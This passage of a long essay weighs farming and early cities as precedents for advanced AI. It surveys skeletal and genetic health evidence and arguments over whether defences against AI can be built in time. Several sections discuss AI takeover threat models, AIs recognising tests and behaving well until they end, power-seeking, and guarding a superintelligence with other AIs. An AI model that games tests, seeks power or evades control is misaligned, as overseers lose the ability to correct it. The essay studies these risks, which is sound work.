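The claim about farming is much older than Manheim's essay. In a 1987 article in *Discover* magazine, the physiologist Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". He argued that farmers gave up a varied diet for a few starchy crops, risked famine when one of those crops failed, and lived close enough together to infect each other. He also argued that farming led to class divisions, because a few people could control the stored grain. The political scientist James C. Scott took the argument further in *Against the Grain* (2017), describing the early farming village as a crowded camp of people, livestock, rats and parasites where new diseases could easily develop.

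In the Irish Examiner article *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?*, the environmental campaigner Tony Lowes cites Diamond and warns that AI, like farming, could raise total wealth while making many people's lives worse.

Diamond relied on evidence from skeletons. Children who are often ill or hungry grow less, so short adult skeletons suggest illness or hunger in childhood. Both can also leave grooves in the tooth enamel and porous patches on the skull. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review of how human growth has changed, reports that research in the 1980s found shorter adults and more bone disease in many places that took up farming. Later studies have mostly found the same, though in a few places height held steady or rose slightly for a while.

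Bones are an unreliable guide to health for at least two reasons. First, a porous patch takes time to form, so a child who dies quickly of an infection leaves a skeleton without one. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that a cemetery full of damaged bones may therefore hold people who were strong enough to survive being ill. Second, height depends heavily on genes. Migrants brought farming to much of Europe, and if they were genetically shorter, their skeletons would be shorter even if their children ate well. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that Europe's hunter-gatherers carried genes for tallness and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived.

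Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effects of genes on height from those of childhood conditions. They studied 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago and for whom they had both DNA and a height estimate from the long bones. For each person, they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many DNA variants associated with height in modern Europeans. They then compared each person's estimated height with the height predicted from the score.

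Neolithic people were 3.82 cm shorter than their genes predicted, relative to the foragers before them. The shortfall then shrank from one period to the next:

| Period | Average shortfall relative to foragers |
|---|---|
| Neolithic | 3.82 cm |
| Copper Age | 1.87 cm |
| Bronze Age | 1.12 cm |
| Iron Age | 0.55 cm |

These results support Diamond, but weakly. If there were no real difference between foragers and Neolithic farmers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for each person's broader ancestry, the gap fell to 2.82 cm and that probability rose to 12%, which most researchers would not call a clear finding. In their 2021 preprint, which covered 160 people, the polygenic scores explained only about 4% of the variation in height, so genes that the scores miss could account for part of the gap.

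The preprint also lists earlier studies in which farmers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were around 10 cm shorter than the foragers before them. Its own sample showed a raw difference of only about 4 cm, so the larger figure is probably an overestimate of how much farming reduced people's height.

Based on 407 skeletons from central and south-east Europe, *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. That is shorter than Manheim's 10,000 years, but still more than 200 generations.

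### Disease came with the herds

Ancient DNA also allows a more direct test of Diamond's claim about infection. In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025) searched genetic data from the teeth and bones of 1,313 people, who had lived across Eurasia over a period of 37,000 years, for traces of microbes. They found 3,384 matches to microbes known to cause human disease, including 42 probable cases of plague and 34 of louse-borne relapsing fever, which kills 10% to 40% of the people who catch it.

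Infections that people catch from animals first appear in the data about 6,500 years ago and peak about 5,000 years ago. Sikora and colleagues link them to the spread of livestock and later to the migrations of herders from the Eurasian steppe. They conclude that this change in how people lived increased the burden of infectious disease.

This fits the general claim that farming made people sicker, but farming began about 12,000 years ago, more than 5,000 years before these infections show up. Keeping large herds seems to have mattered more than sowing the first crops. Foragers had infections too. Sikora and colleagues found hepatitis B in Siberia from nearly 10,000 years ago, and probable diphtheria in a hunter-gatherer who lived in Russia more than 11,000 years ago.

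The method works best for microbes that reach high levels in the blood. It could not detect RNA viruses, which include measles and influenza, and it is poor at finding tuberculosis. Sikora and colleagues think some animal infections probably occurred before 6,500 years ago. Their data are better evidence that disease increased than of exactly when the increase began.

They also suggest that steppe herders, after long exposure to animals, may have had some immunity to diseases that killed the Europeans they met, much as European colonists later carried diseases to the Americas. They have not shown that this happened. If it did, the herders' way of life also harmed the farmers whose land they moved into.

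Neither the height data nor the microbial evidence supports Manheim's phrase "greatly worsened health and lifespans" for the whole 10,000 years. The claim about lifespans is the doubtful part, because foragers also had short lives on average. Page and French (2020), in *Reconstructing prehistoric demography*, put the median life expectancy at birth among recent foraging groups at 25.9 years. That figure is low largely because so many children died. Only about 45% to 55% reached 15, but people who reached 45 could expect to live roughly another 20 years. In the farming world, according to Sikora and colleagues, about half of all children died before 15 until around 1850. On these rough figures, children in farming societies were about as likely to reach 15 as children in foraging groups.

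Recent foragers are an imperfect guide to ancient ones. Page and French warn against generalizing from two or three well-studied groups to all of prehistory, because foraging populations differ greatly and are often so small that a few births or deaths change their averages.

Farmers may also have worked harder than foragers. The farming news site Agriland reported on a study of the Agta, a foraging people in the northern Philippines, which found that women in the communities most involved in farming had half as much leisure as women in communities that only foraged. Abigail Page, an anthropologist who worked on the study, told the University of Cambridge that people should be very cautious about applying such results to prehistory. But she said that if the first farmers did work harder, it is puzzling that anyone took up farming.

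### How a population can grow while its members get sicker

Part of the answer is that farming families could leave more descendants even when their children were less healthy. A population grows when women have, on average, more than two children who survive to adulthood. It can therefore grow while the share of children who survive falls, as long as the number of births per woman rises enough to make up for it.

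Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, looked for this trade-off among the Agta. Some Agta move between temporary shelters and live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering. Others have settled in larger camps with permanent buildings and grow some of their food. Page and colleagues tested the blood of 345 people and recorded births and deaths. The more settled camps had more viral and worm infections and more child deaths, but settled mothers still had more children, and more surviving children, than mobile mothers.

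*Demography of grandmothering* (2025), a later study of the Agta, reports 7.7 births per woman in settled camps and 6.6 in mobile ones. At those rates, a settled mother has more surviving children unless her children's survival rate falls below 86% of the mobile rate (6.6 divided by 7.7). For example, if 60% of children in mobile camps grew up but only 54% in settled camps, a mobile mother would have 3.96 grown children and a settled mother would have 4.16, 5% more. If that advantage lasted, settled families would double in number relative to mobile families in about 14 generations, even though their children would be more likely to die young throughout that time.

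The Agta study is the best available demonstration of the mechanism, but it took place in the modern Philippines, where settled camps may have a well or a church and the Agta also trade and work for wages. Families may also settle because they already have many small children, so large families could be a cause of settling as well as a result. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024) covers 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies and gives mixed support. Societies that researchers label as farmers did not have higher fertility than the others. Individual women who did more farming did tend to have more children, though not in every society.

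Evidence from prehistory supports this. A growing population has many children, so many of its dead are children. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) reports that the share of young skeletons in European cemeteries rose after farming arrived. The number of radiocarbon-dated finds, which rises with population because more people leave more rubbish, followed a similar pattern.

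*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes the leading theory, by the demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel. In this account, settled life and energy-rich cereals let women have more children, and the population grew by 1% to 2% a year. At 1%, a village of 100 grows to about 2,000 people in three centuries. Then infections, fouled water, shorter breastfeeding and a poorer diet raised the death rate until it matched the birth rate, and growth stopped. By then there were far more people, and each faced a higher risk of death than the first settlers had.

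It is hard to say how much worse child survival became. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports Bocquet-Appel's estimate that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10. If a population isn't growing, about 44% of children survive to adulthood at 4.5 births per woman, and only 20% at 10. Survival of 44% is similar to that of recent foragers, but 20% is far below the roughly 50% seen in later farming societies, so either the estimate of 10 births is too high or such high fertility did not last long.

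These calculations measure how many descendants people left, which is a poor guide to how well they lived. But they complicate the claim that farming harmed early farmers, most of whom would never have existed if their ancestors had kept foraging. It is hard to say that a choice harmed someone who would not exist without it, a problem the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being, can prefer a large, sickly population to a small, healthy one. Manheim rejects that way of counting. His argument is more persuasive for AI than for farming, because most of the people who would suffer in the next few years are already alive.

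### Whether anyone could have chosen otherwise

The shift to farming can only have been a mistake if someone chose it, and it isn't clear that anyone did. It took thousands of years, so nobody who lived through part of it could have seen the whole. People were farming about 12,500 years ago, but according to the University of Cambridge, farming didn't replace foraging as the main human way of life until around 5,000 years ago. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* traced height, diet and physical activity in the central Mediterranean over 30,000 years and found that the changes linked to farming extended for millennia before and after the transition.

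Each step toward farming probably made sense to the person who took it, because someone who scattered seed near a camp had more to eat the next year. *Human-Plant Coevolution* presents a mathematical model of how such steps can reinforce each other. In the model, people tend useful plants, and the plants evolve to become more useful. The extra food supports more people, who need more food and so tend the plants more intensively.

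Returning to foraging became harder as the population grew. If a valley can feed 100 foragers or 300 farmers, 100 people living there can give up farming whenever they like. Once 300 people live there, a return to foraging would leave 200 of them without food. A single family could still leave to forage on empty land, if there was any.

Refusing to farm did not protect people either. Diamond argued that farmers multiplied until they could push foragers off all but the poorest land, however healthy the foragers were. Ancient DNA fits this at least in Europe, where incoming farmers largely replaced the earlier population in many places. Foragers who understood the drawbacks of farming could have rejected it and still lost their land to neighbours who farmed. AI companies often make a similar argument, that if they held back, their rivals would go ahead anyway.

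Some scholars think people had more freedom than this. The historian Ian Morris describes the dispute in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*. At Sungir, north-east of Moscow, hunter-gatherers some 34,000 years ago buried several people, including children, in clothes sewn with thousands of handmade beads, alongside straightened mammoth tusks. In a later society, archaeologists would take this for the burial of a ruling family. Morris says most of them think a few people at such sites had gained control of an unusually rich food supply. A minority think humans could always have built complex societies but for a long time preferred not to. On the minority view, the move to kings and taxes was an avoidable mistake. Abandoned early settlements give that view some support.

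In the Irish Examiner, Lowes points out that early farmers never agreed to the landlords and sickness that followed over the generations. Those farmers made their decisions over thousands of years without noticing, whereas a few AI companies are making theirs over months, and governments can see them doing it. Morris nevertheless expects AI to become as unstoppable as a biological process. But judging by the valley, refusing gets harder as people become dependent, and most businesses could still work without AI.

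### Early states as protectors and extractors

Scott argued that the first states were closer to protection rackets than to the protective institutions described in the argument from cities, and that grain made these states possible. Wheat grows above ground and ripens all at once, so a tax collector knows when to arrive and can see how much there is. The farmer has to store the harvest, and the collector can weigh it, divide it and carry it away. Cassava is much harder to tax, because it can stay in the ground for many months until the family wants it and rots within days of being dug up. In Scott's account, early rulers were always short of workers, so they captured people in war and tried to stop them from running away, and some city walls may have served to keep taxpayers in as well as enemies out.

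Scott himself stressed that people grew grain for thousands of years before the first states, so grain alone can't have been enough to create them. His evidence for forced labour is also uneven, because records survive only from early states that kept accounts, and those accounts cover what officials cared about.

The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali tested Scott's idea about grain in *The Origin of the State* (2022). The usual theory is that fertile land produced a surplus that supported rulers, so productive land of any kind should have led to states. If Scott is right, it should matter whether the land favours cereals over roots and tubers. They compared soil and climate data with records of how pre-industrial societies governed themselves. They also used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which changed what farmers in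 many places could grow. They found that cereals led to more hierarchy, but found no similar effect from productive land.

Their explanation allows protection a larger role than Scott's does. Stored grain attracts bandits, so the people who store it need someone to guard it. It also allows a ruler to collect the taxes that pay the guards. In this account, farmers get protection in return for their taxes, though they may have little say over how high those taxes are.

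Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring go further in defence of early governments in *The Economic Origins of Government* (2023). They studied what happened when rivers changed course in southern Iraq, where the first cities grew. When a river moved away, farmers could no longer water their fields from it directly and needed canals, which many households had to dig and maintain together. The land also became less productive, so there was less for a ruler to seize. States, canals and administrative buildings tended to appear in these places, which states should have avoided if they began mainly as extractors.

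This is strong evidence that some of the first governments solved a real problem for their people, but it doesn't show that they went on serving them. Officials who organise canal repairs need records of who farms which field and how much labour each household owes, and a later ruler can use those records to collect taxes or raise an army. Mayshar's study covers many more societies, while Allen's focuses on the region that matters most for early cities. The two results are compatible if people accepted government for protection and grain explains how it grew.

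Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge, author of *Goliath's Curse*, makes the most sweeping case against early states and applies it to AI. He calls civilisation "Goliath" because he thinks it consists mainly of hierarchies in which some people dominate others. In El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now*, he says these hierarchies grow around resources that people can loot, and he counts data among them today. Wealth and power then gather at the top, which makes a society brittle and slow to correct its mistakes. When such a society collapses, he says, life often improves for many people outside the elite. He also says AI accelerates surveillance and arms races.

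Morris's history gives reasons to doubt that last claim. When states around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed in about 1200 BCE, the population crashed too and took centuries to recover. Kemp warns against myths of mass death in such collapses, and some of the missing people may have moved to places where archaeologists don't find them. But it is hard to believe that this explains most of a decline that lasted for centuries. Pinker, who argues that violence has declined over the long run, would add that states stopped many of the feuds between their subjects. Manheim thinks this claim relies too heavily on evidence from modern foragers, who fight over land that farmers have already made scarce.

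Kemp wants higher taxes on wealth, limits on surveillance, and decisions made by assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. His worry about who controls the defences applies to some proposals for AI agents. A register that ties every agent to its owner would help investigators trace an attack, but it would also let a government see what each citizen was using AI to do, much as a tax collector could see what each farmer had grown when the wheat was ripe.

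## The case that advanced AI is unlike a city or a farm

Manheim disputes how much the great transitions benefited the people who lived through them. Other critics are willing to accept the whole history of cities as defenders of concentration tell it, but object to step 5, the claim that AI, like cities, is dangerous, worth having and possible to defend against. They agree that AI is dangerous, but doubt that people can build defences against it, or build them in time.

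### No second attempt

Bostonians rebuilt after each great fire, and enough of them survived to work out what had gone wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, thinks people would not get that chance with artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he compares developing ASI to projects in which nobody could go back and fix a mistake.

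NASA landed Viking 1 on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio so that they could fix faults. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update mistakenly overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send a correction.

Another was the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders had studied the First World War carefully. They expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans came through faster, and France fell. A reader asked whether Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is harder to prepare for than an asteroid because earlier experience would be worth so little. Yudkowsky answered by comparing the Maginot Line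 with city policing, and said the difference is that a city can try again after its police fail but a country can't once it has been conquered.

If he is right, the history of city defences is a poor guide to AI, because people built most of those defences after disasters. The claim that AI's benefits outweigh its harms would also be hard to support, since nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

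Other researchers accept that some mistakes with AI would be final, but expect to learn most of what they need from recoverable ones. Readers of *Irretrievability* collected several statements of this view. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects people to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks developers might learn from catching AIs that attempt to take over. Sam Marks, another researcher, adds that AIs may be bad at deceiving people when they first try.

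Yudkowsky doubts that what people learn from weaker AIs will be enough, because an AI too weak to kill everyone is in a different position from one that could. He compares relying on those lessons to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The dispute is about how much of what people learn from weak systems applies to strong ones, which neither side has measured.

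In spaceflight, a team with only one launch can still benefit from other teams' failures. A former aerospace engineer commented on the essay that about half of the early cubesats, small satellites often built by students, never made contact or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, partly because teams could buy parts that had already flown. However, the later satellites closely resembled the earlier ones, and a superintelligence might be much less like earlier AIs.

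Developers may also have to build advanced AI safely several times in a row. A commenter who has taken part in wargames at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects each generation of AI to help build the next, with a chance of disaster each time. If each generation carries an independent one-in-three chance of disaster, the chance of surviving two is about 44%, and the chance of surviving five is about 13%.

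The same commenter describes two ways to improve these odds. Developers could make their tests so realistic that the dangerous attempt is no longer really the first, or add enough monitoring and redundancy that they could recover from a failure. Either would make AI more like a city. Crawford's half-measures would be useful even if they could never stop a superintelligence, because they would make it safer to learn from the systems that come before one.

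Killing everyone is also hard. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so a disaster that wrecks civilisation might still leave survivors who could adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why those survivors would fail to adapt. But living in many places does not protect people from permanent disempowerment, which the paper also describes. They would stay alive, and perhaps prosper, but lose all influence over the future.

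A small group of people could also cause an irrecoverable loss, even if no AI escapes control. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* (2022) that technology gives small groups more and more power, until a few people can destroy the species. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen describes the danger as a "recipe for ruin", a set of cheap, simple instructions that a small group with ordinary education could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen expects people to discover one eventually, and superintelligence to speed up the discovery.

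Nielsen adds that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on which defences already exist. A virus that would devastate one population may not harm an immune one. This supports Buterin's plan to develop protective technologies first. But Nielsen thinks some recipes might be almost impossible to defend against, and that the only safe course in those cases is to stop developing the technology that leads to them.

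### An opponent that plans

A capable AI might study the defences around it and look for a gap, which a fire or a cholera outbreak can't do. Bacteria can evolve resistance to the drugs that people use against them, but they don't plan. If an AI does look for gaps, a defence that worked well last year may fail this year because the AI has found a way around it.

Advanced AI is also harder to test, because an AI that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. Engineers can put a dummy in a space capsule and learn how it would carry an astronaut, because the capsule behaves the same way with either. The commenter from the wargames asks readers to imagine capsule software that can always detect whether it is in a test, and whose code nobody can understand.

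An AI doesn't have to be hostile to seek power. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a system may do better at almost any task if it keeps running and has more resources, so it may choose actions that secure both. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power.

The best reply is that police help even though criminals plan too. Burglars look for open windows and learn when patrols pass. A town can't stop every burglary, but it can make burglary harder and riskier, so many would-be burglars give up or get caught. Defenders of AI systems can do the same by limiting what each agent can reach and by keeping and checking records.

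Police forces succeed by reducing the number of crimes, and a city can survive the crimes that remain. The comparison with crime works well for AI agents that commit fraud or break into websites. It is much weaker for an attempt to seize control of a country, where one success may be enough. Deterrence also depends on the offender having something to lose. A burglar fears prison, but it isn't clear what would deter an AI agent that its operator can delete and restart at any time.

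### Guards who are no match for the guarded

A medieval watchman was about as strong and clever as the thief he chased, and most of the town was on his side. People guarding a superintelligence would not be evenly matched with it. They might have to use other AIs as guards, and would then need a reason to trust those AIs. Either way, it is doubtful that people could build the defences themselves.

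Some optimists reply that rulers have kept control of coerced populations for millennia. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026) gives the usual answer that enslaved people had limited power and broadly human goals, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien.

Hanson has a better precedent in large organisations. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he observes that they are in effect superintelligences compared with any one person, yet people mostly keep them under control, and competition between them keeps them tolerable. For example, an aircraft manufacturer can design a plane that no single employee could, but government inspectors can still ground it.

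This precedent is flawed because organisations consist of people, who quarrel, resign, talk to journalists and breathe the same air as everyone else. One of Hanson's critics added that training adjusts every part of a neural network towards a single objective, whereas a chief executive can't alter employees' brains in this way. But groups of AI agents may also disagree among themselves, as the reluctance of some agents in the Hugging Face break-in suggests.

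The economist James Miller gives gloomier precedents in his catalogue *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (January 2026). Augustus created the Praetorian Guard to protect Rome's emperors, but its soldiers later murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne. Egypt's Ayyubid sultans bought boys from the steppe, cut them off from their families and trained them as cavalry, known as Mamluks, who would be loyal only to the ruler. The Mamluks eventually replaced the dynasty. Miller thinks people who put powerful AI in charge of their defences could be making the same mistake.

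Most modern cities have armed police who could probably seize the town hall if they all agreed to. They rarely do, partly because courts, elected officials, the army and the press also have power, and partly because officers live among the people they police. This suggests dividing the work of guarding AI among several systems from different developers, with people controlling the electricity and computers. Yudkowsky answers that superintelligences could reach agreements with one another at humanity's expense, and that if this arrangement failed, nobody could try another.

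Even loyal AI guards can't protect people who ignore their warnings. In several of the AI Futures Project's wargames, AIs slightly more capable than people told their chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The chief executives overruled them because rivals were close behind. A wargame is only evidence of how its players expect people to behave, but competition has led companies in many other industries to overrule similar warnings.

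### Months instead of centuries

One objection to the comparison is that people may not build defences against AI in time, even if such defences are possible. London grew for many centuries before it had modern sewers, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Defences that arrive a century late can still save a city's later residents, but a century is far too long to wait if the hazard changes every year.

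Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences at time t, and C_control(t) is the ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and stop those systems. If AI's capabilities grow faster than control does, the gap widens. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so this is a way of thinking about the problem, not a measurement. A widening gap can still be safe if control began with a large margin, and a steady gap can already be dangerous.

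One reader of Yudkowsky's essay reinterpreted his examples as a race between drifting off course and steering back. Viking's engineers could no longer steer at all once they lost the antenna. French commanders underestimated how quickly the Germans would advance and overestimated how quickly their own troops would respond. On this view, speed and irrecoverable loss are closely linked, because a fast enough failure is over before anyone can correct it.

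Nielsen quotes an older version of the worry, from the mathematician John von Neumann in 1955. Von Neumann wrote that people had absorbed earlier accelerations by extending "the area of operations", but that the effects of new technology now covered the whole earth. Residents of a crowded city could build suburbs, and the unhappiest could move away, but nobody can move away from a hazard that is everywhere. Von Neumann was still fairly hopeful, because humanity had come through similar tests before, with varying amounts of trouble. Like Makrehchi's list of upheavals, that hope rests only on cases that people survived.

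Defenders of the city approach can reply that the defences may speed up too. Bazalgette's workmen dug London's sewers by hand, but a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, and AI can help write it. People can also act before the first disaster. A reader of Schneier's essay pointed to the Y2K bug, a fault that would have made many computers misread the year 2000. Programmers spent years fixing it, and little went wrong. But they knew what the fault was and exactly when it would cause errors, and nobody has that information about AI.

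A fast public health response needs a lot of groundwork. Doctors and laboratories must report certain diseases, and they know whom to tell. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* contrasts this with AI, which had no comparable system in 2024, and argues that the risk was growing far faster than the response. Governments have since begun to require reports of some AI incidents, but epidemiologists have had generations to learn what to report and how to respond.

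### A city cannot copy itself

Once a company has trained an AI, it can run as many copies as it has computers for. Tokyo can't be copied like this, because people would have to build the second city, move there and have children, who take years to grow up.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use the speed of copying to answer people who think an AI would need a whole civilisation behind it to be dangerous. On the book's website, in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they estimate that around 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, shortly after its release. A human population growing at 1% a year, as early farming villages may have done, takes almost 1,400 years to grow a millionfold. Making a million copies of an AI takes only as long as starting it on a million machines, if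 the machines exist. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't put much weight on the comparison with a population, because one copy of an AI is not much like one person.

Concentration in the city's sense can therefore appear almost overnight, before anyone has built safeguards comparable to a city's drains. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a trick that fools one will often fool all of them, whereas some people survive an epidemic because their immune systems differ. This is a particular problem for Washburn. A city can teach newcomers its customs because they arrive gradually and can learn from residents who already know the rules. It would find this much harder if a million identical newcomers arrived on the same morning.

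Copying helps defenders as well. A developer who corrects a fault in a model can replace every copy it runs, while a city has to lay sewers street by street. The copies also need chips and electricity, which a government can find more easily than it can find a gang of thieves. These advantages are greatest when one company runs all the copies. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep running the faulty version.

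### Conquest, mercenaries and space probes

Critics of the city comparison have their own precedents. Miller's catalogue lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with cases from history, biology or business. To show how a small group can overpower a large society, he uses Hernán Cortés, who defeated the Aztec Empire with a small expedition by recruiting its discontented subjects as allies. To show how quickly things can go wrong, he uses Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In August 2012, old test code began making trades by mistake, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes while its engineers tried to work out what to switch off.

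These cases answer the common objection that such things never happen. They don't show how often such things happen, because Miller looked for disasters. He left out the many bodyguards who never murdered their employers and the automated trading systems that worked as intended. This choice of cases makes his list discouraging, much as Makrehchi's choice makes his list encouraging. Miller also says that he wrote his list with extensive help from AI, which makes it easy to produce long lists of examples for almost any thesis.

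His precedents still help show who could recover from a failure. Investors in the trading firm Knight Capital lost their money, but the stock market carried on and other firms could learn from the mistake. The Aztecs' descendants survived the Spanish conquest, but the Aztec state never got a second chance to defend itself. An AI failure would be more like Knight Capital's if it stayed inside one part of the world, and more like the conquest if it spread.

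Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and they want governments to agree internationally to prevent it. They draw their favourite precedents from engineering because they think good engineers succeed mainly by recognising which projects are beyond them. Yudkowsky writes that an aerospace engineer can build a probe that usually works, but would refuse to build a contagious virus that makes everyone immortal.

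Even comparing advanced AI to a space probe may understate the risk. Steven Adler, who has worked in AI safety for nearly a decade, notes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an agency whose spacecraft crashes can pay for another attempt. The agency loses hundreds of millions of dollars and a few years, but if humans lost control of a superintelligence, they might lose everything.

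### Hazards that people banned, managed or phased out

Chemistry offers less extreme precedents. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) compares AI with three products of the industrial age, each of which societies dealt with differently.

In 1913 a flask of mustard gas broke in a Berlin laboratory and put a chemist in hospital for two months. Four years later, armies were using the gas on the Western Front. In 1925, only twelve years after the accident, governments agreed to ban the use of chemical weapons in war. The ban contained the hazard but did not end it. Countries could still manufacture the weapons, and Italy and Iraq later used mustard gas anyway.

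Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer explosive for tunnelling and demolition. By 1870 the Prussians were using it against French forts, and assassins soon used it too. Dynamite was too useful to ban, so governments licensed it and regulated its storage. This is the closest of the three to how cities dealt with fire.

Leaded petrol is the most worrying case, because people knew of the danger early. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons at Harvard, warned in 1925 that leaded petrol endangered public health. Ethanol would have worked too, but General Motors couldn't patent it. Leaded petrol remained standard for about fifty years and did the most damage in densely populated places, where there were more cars. It harmed the brains of millions of children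 before governments phased it out. The defence lag here had more to do with who profited from delay than with a lack of knowledge.

Changing Lanes draws a different lesson from each of the three products: governments should agree not to spread the most dangerous kinds of AI, defenders should have access to powerful tools, and developers should listen to their critics early. All three lessons are compatible with building AI, and one is a restriction. But a single general-purpose model might have the properties of all three products. Even mustard gas doesn't fit neatly into its category, since doctors later developed cancer drugs from closely related chemicals.

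These cases support the argument from cities in one important way, because societies eventually responded to all three, but each left plenty of people alive to respond.

### Whether great transitions carry everyone along

Hanson thinks AI should be compared with the rise of humans, of farming and of industry, the three biggest jumps in growth so far, rather than with any single invention. Each may have begun with one underlying innovation, but he argues that large parts of the existing world grew together, "not one tiny part suddenly exterminating all the rest". If AI follows this pattern, many companies and countries will advance at about the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to conquer the others. He also expects the next transition to take roughly a decade, which he thinks is long enough for ordinary testing to reveal badly aligned systems.

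This is a reply to both the fear of a single fatal attempt and the fear of speed. How persuasive it is depends on who counts as part of the world that grew. The first modern humans were a small population in Africa, and every other human species has since disappeared, though some of their genes survive in people today. Farmers displaced most foragers. Industry spread more widely, but it began in one country, which used it to help build an empire. The people who shared in the growth were mostly those who could adopt the new way of life, and it is uncertain whether biological humans could adopt the one that advanced AI would bring.

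The estimate of a decade is also shaky because, as one of Hanson's readers objected, three transitions are too few to predict the timing of a fourth with any confidence. Hanson's case against a sudden takeover is stronger, since none of the earlier transitions happened within days or weeks. Anyone who expects an AI to take over that quickly is predicting something unprecedented and needs to support it with an argument about how AI works.

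### Choosing the analogy to fit the conclusion

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett warns that people often mistake an analogy for an argument. He cites the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee that may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why the comparison uses a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. Either animal could illustrate what might happen without showing how likely it is. He suspects that people choose the animal that frightens or reassures in the way they want.

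Barnett accepts that an analogy can explain an idea or show that something is possible. To estimate how likely it is, he thinks one should look for all the relevant cases, including counterexamples, and count them. Otherwise it is better to argue directly from how AI systems work.

He aimed this mainly at people who fear AI, but it applies equally to those who don't. The city appeals to optimists as a precedent because most readers live in one and are glad of it. Hanson's other comparisons are just as selective. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* reproduces a 2022 passage in which he likens fears of AI to fears of letting in too many immigrants or giving young people too much freedom. Few readers want to side with those fears, but their reluctance isn't evidence about what an AI will do.

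Barnett's own picture of the future is open to the same criticism. He expects AIs to arrive gradually, share many human concepts and fill roles people designed for them, and he calls this a straightforward extension of current trends. A commenter replied that "straightforward" is itself a metaphor and that no detailed model supports the picture. Barnett had said he offered it as a picture, not an argument.

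AgentMa raises the opposite problem, that a critic can reject any precedent by declaring that AI is different. If the critic assumes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would overcome every obstacle, and that AI doesn't exist yet, no evidence could count against the claim. This objection is strongest against confident predictions about what a superintelligence would do. It is much weaker against the points about speed and copying, since we can already see companies release new models within months and run them in huge numbers.

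The disagreement may therefore be less about AI than it seems. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disputes about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology has changed society and will change it. Evidence about the past can settle only part of such a dispute, but it can test the precedents each side uses. Applying Barnett's standard to cities would mean counting the towns that people limited or abandoned as well as those that built sewers, and checking whether the sewers had the effects attributed to them.

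## Whether water and sewers made cities healthy

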